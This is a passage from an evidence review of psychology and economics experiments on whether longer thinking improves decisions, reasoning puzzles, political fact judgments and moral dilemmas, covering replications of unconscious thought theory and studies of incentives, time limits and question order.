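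This conflicts with Payne and colleagues' finding that a long fixed period made choices worse, and with Nieuwenstein and van Rijn's own earlier comparison. In 2012 they compared 24 people who deliberated for a fixed three minutes with 32 who set their own pace, and found 54% correct in the first group and 84% in the second. They called this exploratory because they had not planned the comparison and the groups came from different experiments. Another exploratory finding was that men did better after deliberating while women tended to do better after distraction. Neither pattern reappeared with 399 students.

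Payne's result could still be right for the kind of choice he studied. His participants saw the facts about the lotteries in random order and had to piece each lottery together. In the larger experiment, the facts were grouped by option, so students could form an opinion of one car before seeing the next. If memories of scattered numbers become less accurate within a minute or two, people who must keep thinking may end up choosing on worse evidence than they had at the start. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the lottery result needs a replication as large as the one for cars.

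The 399-student experiment is weaker evidence about the effects of three minutes of thinking than it seems. Students in the three-minute group estimated afterwards that they had needed about 37 seconds to decide. In the 2012 experiment, 32 of the 48 students said they had spent the remaining time thinking about something else. The 399-student experiment may therefore have compared 23 seconds of deliberation with slightly more than that, followed by two minutes of waiting.

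Within each group, students who chose correctly had not thought longer than those who chose wrongly. In the self-paced group, those who chose correctly averaged 21.7 seconds and the others 25.0. Because these students chose how long to think, we can't infer the effect of extra time from this comparison.

### Doctors and difficult cases

Medical diagnosis is in one respect a better test than choosing between imaginary cars, because real patients have confirmed diagnoses. In 2010 de Vries and colleagues had clinical psychology students read two complex case descriptions, then either think for four minutes or solve a word-finding puzzle. The distracted students' diagnoses matched those in the casebook significantly more often. Some scholars then began to recommend unconscious thought to clinicians.

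Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, combined this study with three later ones on clinicians and medical students. The average effect was 0.14 in favour of distraction, with a range from −0.16 to 0.43, which is too wide to rule out a useful benefit. But Bayes factors for the separate comparisons mostly favoured no effect. The theory's supporters had suggested that experts should gain most from distraction, yet in the pooled data distracted experts made slightly worse diagnoses (−0.14) and distracted novices slightly better ones (0.24), though the true effect could be zero in either group.

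Vadillo and colleagues also point out that deliberation did not produce consistently better diagnoses than an immediate answer. In a 2015 study by Woolley and colleagues, family physicians could deliberate for as long as they needed on three difficult cases, but the median time they took was seven seconds. They apparently felt they had finished thinking by the time they finished reading, although only about one in five diagnoses was right on the two hardest cases.

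### The defence, and where the claim stands

In 2016 Dijksterhuis and Strick defended the theory in a review article. They argued that people who work on a problem for months or years make progress even while attending to other things, most likely when the problem is complex, important or interesting to them. If so, an undergraduate's three-minute choice among invented cars is a poor test of the theory. This is a reasonable point, but the early experiments that made the theory famous also used such choices, so supporters can't cite the 2006 result as evidence and reject the much larger replication for using the same task.

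The negative findings also don't cover later satisfaction with a choice, because Acker and Nieuwenstein and colleagues both left out experiments on it. Dijksterhuis and van Olden had reported in 2006 that distraction can make people happier with what they chose. Nieuwenstein and colleagues found only eight such comparisons in five articles, too few to support much of a conclusion. Breaks in creative problem solving are also a separate question, since someone stuck on a puzzle needs a new idea, while someone choosing a car already has the options in front of her.

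Publications on unconscious thought theory rose until 2011 and then slowly fell, while citations kept growing, according to Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022). An automatic search of 44 of the articles found 534 statistical tests, of which 64% were significant. A statistical model of the same results suggested that only about 30% should have been, with a range from 10% to 50%, which points to selective reporting. The search could not distinguish tests of the theory from incidental ones, so its results are better evidence about the literature as a whole than about any one finding. Newell and Shanks's critical review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, had already questioned the broader trend of explaining decisions by an intelligent unconscious.

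In 2015 Nieuwenstein and colleagues called the unconscious-thought advantage an intriguing but speculative hypothesis until a large enough experiment confirms it. That is still a fair description in 2026. Distraction may have a small benefit in some special setting, but the evidence doesn't support using it before a decision such as choosing an apartment.

### Why more thought did not beat less

The experiments support two conclusions. Distraction does not beat deliberation, and longer deliberation did not beat shorter deliberation or, in Acker's pooled data, an immediate choice. The collapse of the unconscious-thought advantage is therefore not evidence that deliberating longer helps. The evidence for the second conclusion is thinner, because most experiments had other aims, but it agrees with Thorsteinson and Withrow's apartment study, in which four minutes of thinking changed nothing.

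Nieuwenstein and colleagues think that most people make up their minds while they are reading the facts. The distracted people then remember their choice while they do the puzzle, and the deliberators search their memories for facts that support theirs. Neither group does anything likely to change its answer, so both do equally well. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren had described deliberation in much the same way, citing research in which people form an early judgment and then interpret later information to fit it, even after a warning not to. The two sides disagree mainly about whether unconscious thought during the puzzle works any better.

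If this is right, the extra minutes were wasted because of how people used them. About four in ten choices in the 399-student experiment were wrong, so there was plenty of room for improvement. But the students had only names, pictures and fading memories to work with, and no method for checking their first impression. Rey's deliberators had all the facts on paper, but they had no particular method either, and they did worse than people who answered at once.

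In one of the medical studies, Mamede and colleagues (2010) had physicians diagnose complex cases by following a set procedure for thinking them through. The physicians did significantly better this way than when they were distracted, but medical students did not. The physicians had a procedure and enough knowledge to use it, while most people in these experiments had neither.

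## Assigned and chosen thinking time: experiments since 2011

Students who stopped after about 23 seconds chose among imaginary cars about as well as students who had to wait three minutes, but both groups had little to check their impressions against. Other researchers have studied thinking time with problems that have right answers. They recorded people's answers before and after reflection, made them wait before answering, told them to reflect, or offered them a month's income for being right. More time usually helped a little, and it helped least when people didn't know how to solve the problem.

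### One question, two answers

In 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues used the two-response method to track how a person's answer changes while she thinks. She sees a problem and gives the first answer that comes to mind, then sees the same problem again and can take as long as she wants before giving a final answer. An experiment that compares a hurried group with an unhurried one can't track this change in any one person, though it does measure how much worse people do in a hurry.

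In the bat-and-ball problem, a participant might first say that the ball costs 10 pence. She might then notice that the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together £1.20, which is 10 pence over the stated total, and change her answer to 5 pence. An ordinary experiment would record only the 5 pence, so she would look the same as someone who saw the right answer immediately.

The traditional view, which Daniel Kahneman popularized in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, is that quick intuition proposes an answer and slower deliberation sometimes corrects it. If so, most people who reach the correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem, 5 pence, should have started with 10. In one online test with 88 people, 8 solved the problem on their first try and 28 had it right after unlimited time to reflect. The other 60 still got it wrong.

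The first answers in such a test may not be purely intuitive, because some people will think before answering. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, took stronger precautions against this in four experiments with 419 people. In one experiment they only asked for a quick answer. In another they set a limit of three seconds, about as long as other people had needed just to read the question and click on something. In a third, people had to remember a pattern of four dots while they answered, which left them less capacity for reasoning. The fourth combined the time limit with the memory task.

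Each person answered two kinds of questions. One kind asked which of two groups a person more likely belonged to, given a description. For example, a study includes 995 accountants and 5 clowns, and one participant, picked at random, is described as funny. The description suggests a clown, but accountants outnumber clowns 199 to 1, so the answer is an accountant unless clowns are more than 199 times as likely as accountants to be described as funny. The other kind, syllogisms, asked whether a conclusion follows from two statements. For example, "roses are flowers" is true, but it doesn't follow from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water".

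The table shows what happened to people's answers when the tempting answer was wrong, averaged over the four experiments.

| First answer and final answer | Descriptions | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong both times | 57% | 48% |
| Right both times | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong, then right | 10% | 6% |
| Right, then wrong | 3% | 4% |

Reflection raised accuracy from 33% to 40% on the descriptions and from 46% to 48% on the syllogisms. People kept their first answer nearly nine times out of ten. On the descriptions, they corrected about 15% of their wrong first answers and changed about 10% of their right ones to wrong ones. For the syllogisms the figures were 11% and 8%. People were therefore only slightly more likely to correct a wrong answer than to change a right one to a wrong one, and part of the net gain came from there being more wrong first answers than right ones.

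Of the answers that ended up correct, 75% for the descriptions and 88% for the syllogisms had been correct from the start. Neither the time limit nor the dots made these early correct answers less common. Bago and De Neys conclude that intuition can produce the logical answer as well as the tempting one, and that people usually give the answer with the stronger intuition behind it.

Some of the correct first answers to the tricky questions were lucky guesses, since each question had only two possible answers. The experiments also included control questions, on which the tempting answer was right. If some people guessed at random and everyone else followed the tempting intuition, only the guessers would get the control questions wrong, and they would do so about half the time. First answers to the control questions were wrong 7% of the time for descriptions and 23% for syllogisms, so lucky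 guesses would make up about the same shares of first answers to the tricky questions. First answers to the tricky questions were right 33% of the time for descriptions and 46% for syllogisms. By this rough calculation, guessing accounts for about a fifth of the correct first answers on the descriptions and perhaps half on the syllogisms.

People seemed to have some sense of when to think again. Those who changed their answers had been less confident in their first ones and spent longer reconsidering. Giving a quick first answer doesn't seem to make the final one less accurate. In the larger online experiment that followed the 88-person test, people who answered twice got 59.1% of their final answers right, compared with 58.9% for people who answered once at their own pace.

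Later experiments used the same method on very different tasks. A 2023 study used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink that a word is printed in, such as "red" printed in blue. It again found that people could often answer correctly when they had too little time for deliberate control. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) used trick trivia questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although it was Noah who built the Ark. Some people noticed the error even under time pressure and with a memory task to distract them. People who missed it were less confident than they were about normal questions. The error was also easier to miss when the two names were similar. Moses and Noah are both bearded leaders from the Bible, but hardly anyone would miss the error if the question named Nixon.

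If right answers come mostly from having the right idea early, as these results suggest, extra time can help only people who don't yet have the right idea but can still reach it. It should therefore produce fewer additional right answers than it would if most came from deliberate correction.

### Making people wait

The two-response method gives people unlimited time but doesn't make them use it. In *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024) gave 598 people six puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. One group answered at their own pace, another had at most 30 seconds per puzzle, and the third had to wait a minute before entering each answer.

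According to the researchers' statistical model, people got 43% of the puzzles right at their own pace, 36% with the time limit and 49% with the compulsory minute. On a six-puzzle test, the minute added a little over a third of a correct answer. To the researchers' surprise, people under the time limit gave more wrong answers but were no more likely to give the tempting one, as if the pressure had confused them.

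The gain from waiting, compared with answering at one's own pace, is uncertain. It was clearly significant (p = 0.003) when Bilancini and colleagues treated each of the roughly 3,600 answers as a separate observation. But six answers from one person are not independent, since someone who is good at puzzles will tend to get several right. When the researchers compared people's total scores, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The gap between the hurried group and the waiting group was much larger and was significant in both analyses. In a further, unplanned analysis, waiting helped men but not women. That may well be a coincidence, like the sex difference that Nieuwenstein and van Rijn saw in their experiments on distraction and could not repeat.

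Isler and Yilmaz had found almost no benefit from a 20-second wait on similar puzzles, and suggested trying longer waits. Bilancini and colleagues' result is some evidence that longer waits help. But the participants were online, so some may have used the extra minute to look up the puzzle instead of thinking.

*Deliberation in Guesstimation* (2025) let participants look things up while they deliberated, as people do in real life. They estimated quantities such as the number of smartphone users in Dhaka, first by gut feeling and then again after deliberating aloud. Most final answers were within a factor of ten of the truth. One participant first guessed 10,000 smartphone users, then raised the estimate after learning that millions of people live in Dhaka.

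Many participants got stuck when they ran out of ways to break the problem into parts, and they often said that their approach was probably not the best one. They then tended to give another gut feeling, only slightly better informed than the last. The improvement in the Dhaka estimate came from one fact about the city's population, and the participant might have done just as well by learning that fact first and answering at once. The experiment therefore shows that people can improve an estimate with time and access to facts, but it can't separate the effect of time from the effect of the facts.

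### People who don't know the rule

People who get stuck on a problem may lack something that more thinking can't provide. Kahneman argued in 2000 that people will fail a problem if their intuition favours a wrong answer and they either don't know the rule that would correct it or don't realize that it applies. In that case, people who think more slowly may just apply the wrong method more carefully.

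An online experiment in October 2019 tested this on 1,706 people in the United States. In a session at least a day before the main one, participants answered easy questions that each depended on a single rule of statistics. One question said that Sally owns a car and asked participants to rank how likely it was that the car has Bluetooth speakers, that it is green, and that both are true. The last can't be more likely than either of the others, and nothing in the question suggests otherwise.

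In the main session, participants answered 12 harder questions that depended on the same rules but had a tempting wrong answer. The best known is about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Someone who answered the question about Sally's car correctly clearly has some grasp of the rule, but may still not think of it when reading about Linda.

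The experimenters told one group to give the first answer that came to mind, told another to reflect deeply, and left a third alone. The fast group got 52.2% right, the group left alone 58.9% and the slow group 61.6%. Hurrying lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, while the instruction to reflect raised it by only 2.7. The slow group also happened to know slightly more of the rules, and once the researchers accounted for that, the remaining gain was small enough to be chance. Another group, who could win 50 cents for a right answer, did about two points better than the group left alone.

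Knowing the rule made a much bigger difference. Among people who received no intervention, those who had missed both easy questions about a rule got 26.5% of the matching hard questions right, compared with 68.5% for those who had answered both correctly. Some of this 42-point gap reflects general ability, since people who know one rule tend to know others. To estimate how much, the researchers compared scores on the hard questions with knowledge of an unrelated rule and found a 31-point gap. The remaining 11 points are a rough estimate of how much the specific rule matters, and are four times the gain from the instruction to reflect. However, the experimenters did not assign people to know the rules, so the 11 points may not all be cause and effect.

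The experiment was designed partly to test whether reflection helps people who know the rule. It found no sign of this, as the instruction to reflect was no more useful to them than to people who did not know the rule. The most likely explanation is that people who know a rule and can take their time already use it about as often as they are going to. Rushing may make them use it less often, since the fast instruction seemed to hurt them more than it hurt people who did not know the rule, though the evidence was borderline.

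### A month's income for a right answer

Experiments on reasoning errors usually pay participants a few dollars at most, and economists often object that the participants aren't really trying. Lack of effort may also explain why people gain little from extra time. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested the objection in *Cognitive Biases* by offering very large rewards to 1,236 college students in Nairobi, Kenya.

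Each student first answered two questions with no reward for being right, then two questions of a different type. One of the second pair was chosen at random, and a correct answer to it earned a bonus. For about half of the students the bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30), a normal amount for a laboratory experiment. For the others it was 13,000 shillings, more than the 12,000 that the typical student in the study earned in a month.

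Students who could win a month's income spent 39% longer on each question, or about 72 seconds more, than those who could win the normal amount. The normal bonus had no visible effect on thinking time compared with no bonus.

The questions covered four well-known errors. Some were trick puzzles such as the bat and the ball. Others asked students to work out a probability from a medical test or a car accident. In the medical version, 1% of women have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it will test positive, so a woman with a positive test has about an 8% chance of having cancer. Most people give a much higher number because they pay too little attention to how rare the disease is. Some students got the problem in percentages, and others got it as counts of women, with a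 diagram.

In the card task, a friend claims that every card in his deck with an even number on one side is green on the other. Four cards show a 3, an 8, green and brown, and the student must choose which to turn over to check the claim. The right choices are the 8 and the brown card. Many people choose the green card, which can't disprove the claim whatever is on the back. In a more familiar version, the student must enforce the drinking age in a bar, and the right choices are the person drinking beer and the 16-year-old.

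The table shows how the month's income changed thinking time and accuracy, compared with the normal bonus.

| Task | Seconds per question, normal bonus | Seconds per question, month's income | Right answers, normal bonus | Change in right answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick puzzles | 157 | 213 | 38% | +9.9 |
| Probability, as percentages | 303 | 445 | 11% | −2.7 |
| Probability, as counts with a diagram | 369 | 560 | 25% | +7.5 |
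| Cards, abstract | 175 | 227 | 19% | −4.8 |
| Cards, drinking age | 106 | 135 | 59% | +2.8 |

Only the improvement on the puzzles was statistically significant. The fourth error, anchoring, did not change either. The experimenters used each student's phone number and birth year to generate an arbitrary number that was either about 20 or about 80. They then asked whether some quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number, and asked for an estimate. Students raised their estimates by about half a point for each extra point in the arbitrary number, whether they stood to win a dollar or a month's income.

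The evidence is strongest for the abstract questions, where the experiment can rule out a gain of more than about 4 points. On the two more familiar versions, the true gain could be as high as 18 points for the probability problem and 14 for the cards, so the experiment may have missed a real benefit. Even so, the students got most of the questions wrong. Professional economists and graduate-level students had expected more. The 68 whom Enke and colleagues asked to predict the results thought, on average, that a normal bonus would improve performance by 25% and the large bonus by another 25%.

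Enke and colleagues think that effort makes people rely less on gut feelings but doesn't give them "the right way of looking at the problem". Anyone willing to doubt the answer of 10 pence can disprove it with simple arithmetic. But a student who doesn't see that the rarity of the disease matters won't discover this by going over the percentages for another two minutes. Their explanation fits the online experiment, in which knowing the rule mattered much more than reflection.

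Overconfidence may also explain part of the result. Students rated their confidence afterwards on a scale from 0 to 7 and averaged 6.2 for both the puzzles and the cards, although they got most of the puzzles wrong and did badly on the abstract cards. The size of the bonus barely affected their confidence. People who are sure they are right have little reason to keep looking for mistakes, even when a month's income depends on it.

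### Why slow answers are often wrong

Enke and colleagues also compared slower and faster students within each payment group. A student who spent an extra minute on a question was about one percentage point more likely to get it right. The large bonus led to a much bigger gain on the puzzles, where students spent 56 more seconds and scored almost 10 percentage points higher. The bonus may have made students more careful in other ways, but comparing slower and faster students probably also underestimates the effect of time, because people choose to spend longer on questions they find hard.

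Suppose a student answers some easy and some hard questions, and her chance of being right depends on her thinking time as in these invented figures.

| | After 10 seconds | After 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 90% | 95% |
| Hard question | 55% | 65% |

Suppose thinking for 40 seconds instead of 10 would raise a person's accuracy by 5 percentage points on easy questions and 10 on hard ones. She sensibly spends 10 seconds on each easy question and gets 90% right, and spends 40 seconds on each hard one and gets 65% right. A researcher who has only her times and answers would wrongly conclude that the extra 30 seconds lowered her accuracy by 25 points.

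Comparing answers to the same question reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A question that is easy for one person may be hard for another, who may answer more slowly because she knows less. Even if one person could answer the same question many times without remembering it, her slow answers might be worse than her quick ones.

This can happen when people draw cards to find a deck's more common letter. Someone who knows that every deck has a 60–40 split and stops when one letter is four cards ahead will be right 84% of the time, whether she reaches that lead after 4 cards or 40, so her quick and slow answers are equally accurate.

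Now suppose that half of the decks are split 80–20 and half 55–45, and that she can't tell which kind she has. If one letter is four ahead after only four cards, the deck probably has the 80–20 split, and she will be right 92% of the time. If it takes 20 cards to get there, the deck very likely has the 55–45 split, so a lead of four is weaker evidence and she will be right only 72% of the time. Her slow answers are less accurate than her quick ones because she tends to take longer on harder decks, even though drawing another card from any given deck can only help her on average.

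In 2018 the economists Drew Fudenberg, Philipp Strack and Tomasz Strzalecki proved a general version of this result. They modelled a person who is choosing between two options and doesn't know how much better one is than the other. She gathers noisy evidence and stops when more thinking is no longer worth the time. If her initial beliefs are accurate, her quick choices are more likely to be right than her slow ones. In the older version of the accumulation model, she knows the size of the difference but not which option is better, and her quick and slow choices are equally likely to be right.

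Their model also explains why a sensible person lowers her standards the longer she deliberates. If she still can't choose between two holidays after an hour, they are probably about equally good. Another hour of thought is unlikely to help much, so she should pick one even though she isn't sure. Her slow choices will include more mistakes, but most will be small. This reasoning works less well for questions with a fixed reward for the right answer. A student in Nairobi who chose the wrong cards to turn over lost the same 13,000 shillings however close the choice had felt.

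### Chess moves

Chess is a good way to test these ideas outside the laboratory because professional players make difficult decisions, official clocks record how long each one takes, and a computer that plays better than any human can evaluate every move. The economists Uwe Sunde, Dainis Zegners and Anthony Strittmatter compared the times and evaluations for professional games and found that faster moves were better. They say models like Fudenberg's predict this when players don't know in advance how much the choice of move matters.

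The relation reverses when the time limit itself changes, so it isn't a reason for chess players to move faster. In 2003 the psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to count the errors of the same 23 grandmasters in games with long and short time limits. The grandmasters made substantially more blunders, and bigger ones, in the faster games. Players don't choose the time limit move by move, so the difficulty of a position can't explain this result.

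A 2012 study by Jerad Moxley, Anders Ericsson and colleagues came closer to the two-response method. Chess players thought aloud about tactical positions that had a clear best move, and a program compared the move they favoured at the start with the one they finally chose. The final moves were better for both experts and weaker players, in both easy and difficult positions.

The chess results probably differ from those in Nairobi because chess players have a method for using the time. They know all the rules and can improve on a first idea by working out the opponent's possible replies, any of which may show that a promising move loses a piece. A student working on a problem about breast cancer and percentages has no such method unless she already knows how to combine the numbers.

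### Which problems repay more time, and for how long

Time helps most on problems where people can check their own answers. Chess is the clearest case. Trick puzzles are another, because checking the answer takes only addition. On these, people gained about 6 points from a compulsory minute and 10 from the promise of a month's income, though even then more than half of the puzzles went unsolved. On syllogisms and statistical questions, reflection added between zero and 7 points. On the abstract problems in Nairobi, where most students seem to have lacked the right approach, two more minutes produced no detectable gain.

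The point at which extra thinking time stops helping varies. Isler and Yilmaz saw scores on trick puzzles level off at about 18 seconds each, yet the students in Nairobi improved on similar puzzles by going from two and a half minutes to three and a half. The comparison is rough because the Nairobi times include reading the instructions. Isler and Yilmaz also made people wait, and many of them had probably made up their minds already, while the students in Nairobi had a strong reason to doubt themselves. The gain seems to end when people run out of things to try or become sure of their answer. *What makes us think it through?* reports evidence from four experiments with about 1,200 people that confidence and deliberation are linked. To see whether low confidence makes people think more, the experimenters gave them manipulated feedback about their performance on the bat-and-ball problem or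 on questions about descriptions.

These experiments give little support to the idea that thinking longer makes people worse at problems with right answers. On 3% or 4% of Bago and De Neys's tricky questions, people changed a correct answer to a wrong one, but changes from wrong to right were more common. The students in Nairobi were slightly less accurate on two of the abstract tasks when they thought for longer, but the differences were no larger than chance would explain. Slow answers were often worse than quick ones only when people chose how long to think.

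In all of these studies, people thought for minutes at most and usually had no way to learn anything new in the meantime. A student who can't solve the breast cancer problem in nine minutes may solve it easily after a week, because by then she can find out that the rarity of the disease matters, or ask someone who knows.

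## Whether reflection improves moral and political judgment

Unlike the breast cancer problem, moral questions such as whether it is right to kill one person to save five have no agreed answer. Researchers instead test whether reflection removes the influence of irrelevant factors, such as the order in which people read the questions, whether it makes a person's opinions more consistent with one another, and whether it moves different people in the same direction.

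These tests are indirect. Someone who has overcome one distortion may still be wrong for other reasons. If everyone's judgments shift in the same direction after thinking, they may be correcting a shared mistake or strengthening a shared bias. Political disputes are somewhat easier to study because many of them depend partly on facts.

### Whether better reasoners defend their own side

Motivated reasoning is thinking that aims at a conclusion the thinker wants instead of a true one. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that it can make sense for the individual. One voter's opinion on gun control has almost no effect on gun laws, but she can lose friends by holding the wrong one. She therefore reasons to defend her group's views, and the better she reasons, the better she defends them. If Kahan is right, more deliberation should push Democrats and Republicans further apart even on questions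 of fact.

Kahan and colleagues had found that people who are good with numbers disagree more along party lines about climate change and gun control. In 2017 they tested the idea with an experiment in which people interpreted a small table of results. With slightly simplified numbers, the table might show that 225 of 300 people who used a skin cream got better, compared with 105 of 125 who did not use it. The cream seems to do harm, because 75% of the users got better and 84% of the others did, but it can seem to work at first glance because 225 is more than 105.

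People who were good with numbers were more likely to correctly interpret a table of results for a skin cream. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results from cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and for them, skill with numbers helped mostly when the right answer suited their party. A likely reason is that people check a first impression more carefully when they dislike it, and checking helps only those who can do the arithmetic.

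The experiment randomly assigned the table's topic but not people's skill with numbers, which may be correlated with other traits, such as political knowledge. The result has also held up poorly in later tests. Kahan and Ellen Peters disputed an early report that it had failed to replicate, but in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans.

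Neither side in that exchange varied how long people thought. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) did, in *Fake news, fast and slow*. In their main experiment, 1,012 Americans recruited online judged whether 16 headlines that had appeared on social media described something that had happened. Half of the headlines were true and half false, and each half was split evenly between headlines favouring Democrats and headlines favouring Republicans. About 600 people followed the two-response method, answering first within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots, then seeing the same headline and answering again with no time limit. The others answered once, at their own pace.

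If Kahan is right, reflection should make people believe more of the headlines that suit their party and fewer of those that don't, whether or not they are true. If reflection simply corrects mistakes, it should make people believe fewer false headlines, whichever party they suit. The table compares these predictions with the results. The last column is a rough calculation, based on the researchers' statistical model, of how reflection changed the odds that a person called a headline accurate. The odds are the number of yes answers for each no.

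| Headline | If people defend their side | If reflection corrects mistakes | Change in odds of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, suits own party | more belief | less belief | −32% |
| False, suits other party | less belief | less belief | −31% |
| True, suits own party | more belief | no change | −2% |
| True, suits other party | less belief | no change | +1% |

The results closely fit the second prediction. An earlier test with 623 people, using headlines unrelated to party politics, showed the same pattern.

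Reflection made people better at spotting false stories but did not make them less partisan. On the same rough calculation, the odds that someone believed a true headline were about 40% lower if it favoured the other party, and this gap was as large after reflection as before it. This also differs from Tesser's finding that people's opinions grow more extreme when they think about them, perhaps because people can check a headline's facts against memory.

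A hasty first answer seemed to affect the final one. On headlines that favoured the other party, people who had first answered in a hurry were worse at telling true from false in their final answers than people who had answered only once. There was no such difference on headlines that favoured their own party. The earlier test found the same difference on politically neutral headlines, so headlines that favour a person's own party seem to be the exception.

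Kahan has objected that hardly anyone in such studies believes the false headlines initially. Bago and colleagues accept that their volunteers may not include the people most easily fooled. Headlines also leave little room for motivated reasoning, because a reader who dislikes a table of crime figures can look for flaws in the data, but a reader of one sentence can do little except ask whether it sounds plausible. The headline study is good evidence that a little extra thought makes people more accurate about political facts, but it does not test how thinking affects their judgments about whether a policy is fair.

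### Whether reflection favours the greater good

Moral psychologists have mostly studied reflection with a puzzle about a runaway train that is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another, the only way to stop the train is to push a man into its path. Philosophers call a judgment utilitarian if it favors whatever saves the most lives, and deontological if it follows a moral rule, such as the one against killing, even when more people die as a result.

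The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that deontological judgments come from quick emotional reactions and utilitarian ones from slower reasoning. If so, people who think for longer should give more utilitarian answers. *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) tested this by giving people puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem before moral dilemmas, to prompt reflection. People who did the puzzles first gave more utilitarian answers.

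FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the paper's findings, both classed as failures. In one, people who saw the puzzles first were no more utilitarian than people who didn't.

Experiments that vary thinking time are no clearer. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 543 people judged a set of dilemmas under time pressure and 559 after a delay. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%. Chance could easily produce that difference, which is in the opposite direction from the one Greene predicted. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* lists experiments in which hurrying made people less utilitarian, more utilitarian, or no different. In some, the effect depended on the numbers, such as whether killing one person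 would save five or 500. The 2024 review *Beyond Trolleyology* reached a similar conclusion, and noted that researchers tend to cite the studies that agree with Greene.

A refusal to push the man can have several explanations. The person may care about the rule against killing, may not care much about the number of deaths, or may prefer to do nothing whatever the situation. Newer experiments separate these explanations by varying the dilemmas, so that the rule sometimes requires action and the action sometimes does more harm than good. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices* applied reasons analysis to such dilemmas. According to Kara-Yakoubian (2025) in *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reasons analysis made people more sensitive to moral rules but did not change how much they cared about consequences or how willing they were to act.

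Wilson's explanation for the poster study was that people give too much weight to reasons that are easy to put into words. This might explain the shift toward rules such as "don't kill", but "five deaths are worse than one" is just as easy to state, so the explanation doesn't predict which of the two reflection should favor.

### Strong arguments, weak arguments and two minutes

A better test of moral reflection might be whether people with more time find good arguments more persuasive than bad ones. This test doesn't require knowing the right moral answer, though someone still has to judge which arguments are good.

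In their other experiment, Paxton and colleagues described a brother and sister, both adults, who have sex by mutual consent. Most people condemn this even when they can't say why. Participants also read either a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings' behaviour, and some had time to think before they judged. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one only if they had time to reflect. This result was encouraging because it suggested that time to think helps good arguments persuade people even on a question that provokes disgust.

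*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two preregistered replications in which Czech students were given a strong or a weak argument and either no time or two minutes to reflect. Among the 347 students in the first, neither the quality of the argument nor the time to think made a difference, alone or in combination. Among the 717 in the second, the strong argument was slightly more persuasive than the weak one, but its advantage was no greater for students who had two minutes to reflect.

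Both replications were much larger than the original study, so they provide stronger evidence, but they are not a clean test of the effect of time. If the students in the first replication did not find the strong argument better than the weak one, there was no difference for reflection to enlarge. An argument that impressed American participants may have seemed less convincing to Czech ones, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect might depend on the sample or setting. A fairer test would use arguments that students from the same population had already rated as strong and weak.

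In 2025, *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* reported that medical students who chose to spend longer on a test of moral competence scored higher, but psychology students who took longer did not. The researchers warn that a slow answer may be a sign of indecision or difficulty instead of deeper thought. The same problem affects slow and fast answers to reasoning puzzles.

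### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Professional philosophers are probably the people most likely to benefit from reflecting on such dilemmas, since many have studied the cases for years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged the switch case and one other, in which the hero saves five people either by pushing a man into the train's path or by dropping him there through a trap door.

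The researchers asked half of the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and to think about how they would respond to different versions of the case. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before they could see the question. The instruction to reflect roughly doubled the time they spent on their first case, which was typically 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants.

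The order of the cases made a large difference. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral, people rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average, or slightly good, when they read that case first, and 4.2, or slightly bad, when they read it second. When that case came first, 24% rated flipping the switch the same as pushing the man, compared with 45% when it came second.

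People seem to have adjusted their second answer to match their first. Someone who has just condemned the push feels some pressure to condemn the switch as well. Consistency usually counts as a sign of good judgment, but here the desire for it made people's opinions depend on which case they judged first. A person who thinks through a long series of moral questions and tries to keep her answers consistent could reach different conclusions if she took the questions in a different order.

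The order of the cases influenced the philosophers as much as the other academics, and reflection did not reduce the effect in either group. The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a modest reduction. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these cases, or who said they already had a stable opinion about them, were just as easily swayed. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when the switch case came first, and 56% when it came second. That gap was larger than for the other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance.

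Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found that reflection made no detectable difference to how much a question's wording affected people's answers. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone. When the researchers described the options in terms of lives saved, 32% of the philosophers and 43% of the other academics chose the gamble. When they described the same options in terms of deaths, 79% of the philosophers and 83% of the other academics did.

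People might reasonably change their answers if they take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested something like this. But people's answers to the second scenario moved towards the answers that others gave under the opposite wording, which is hard to explain if they were only interpreting each sentence as they read it. Experts who know the puzzle should also know that the numbers are exact.

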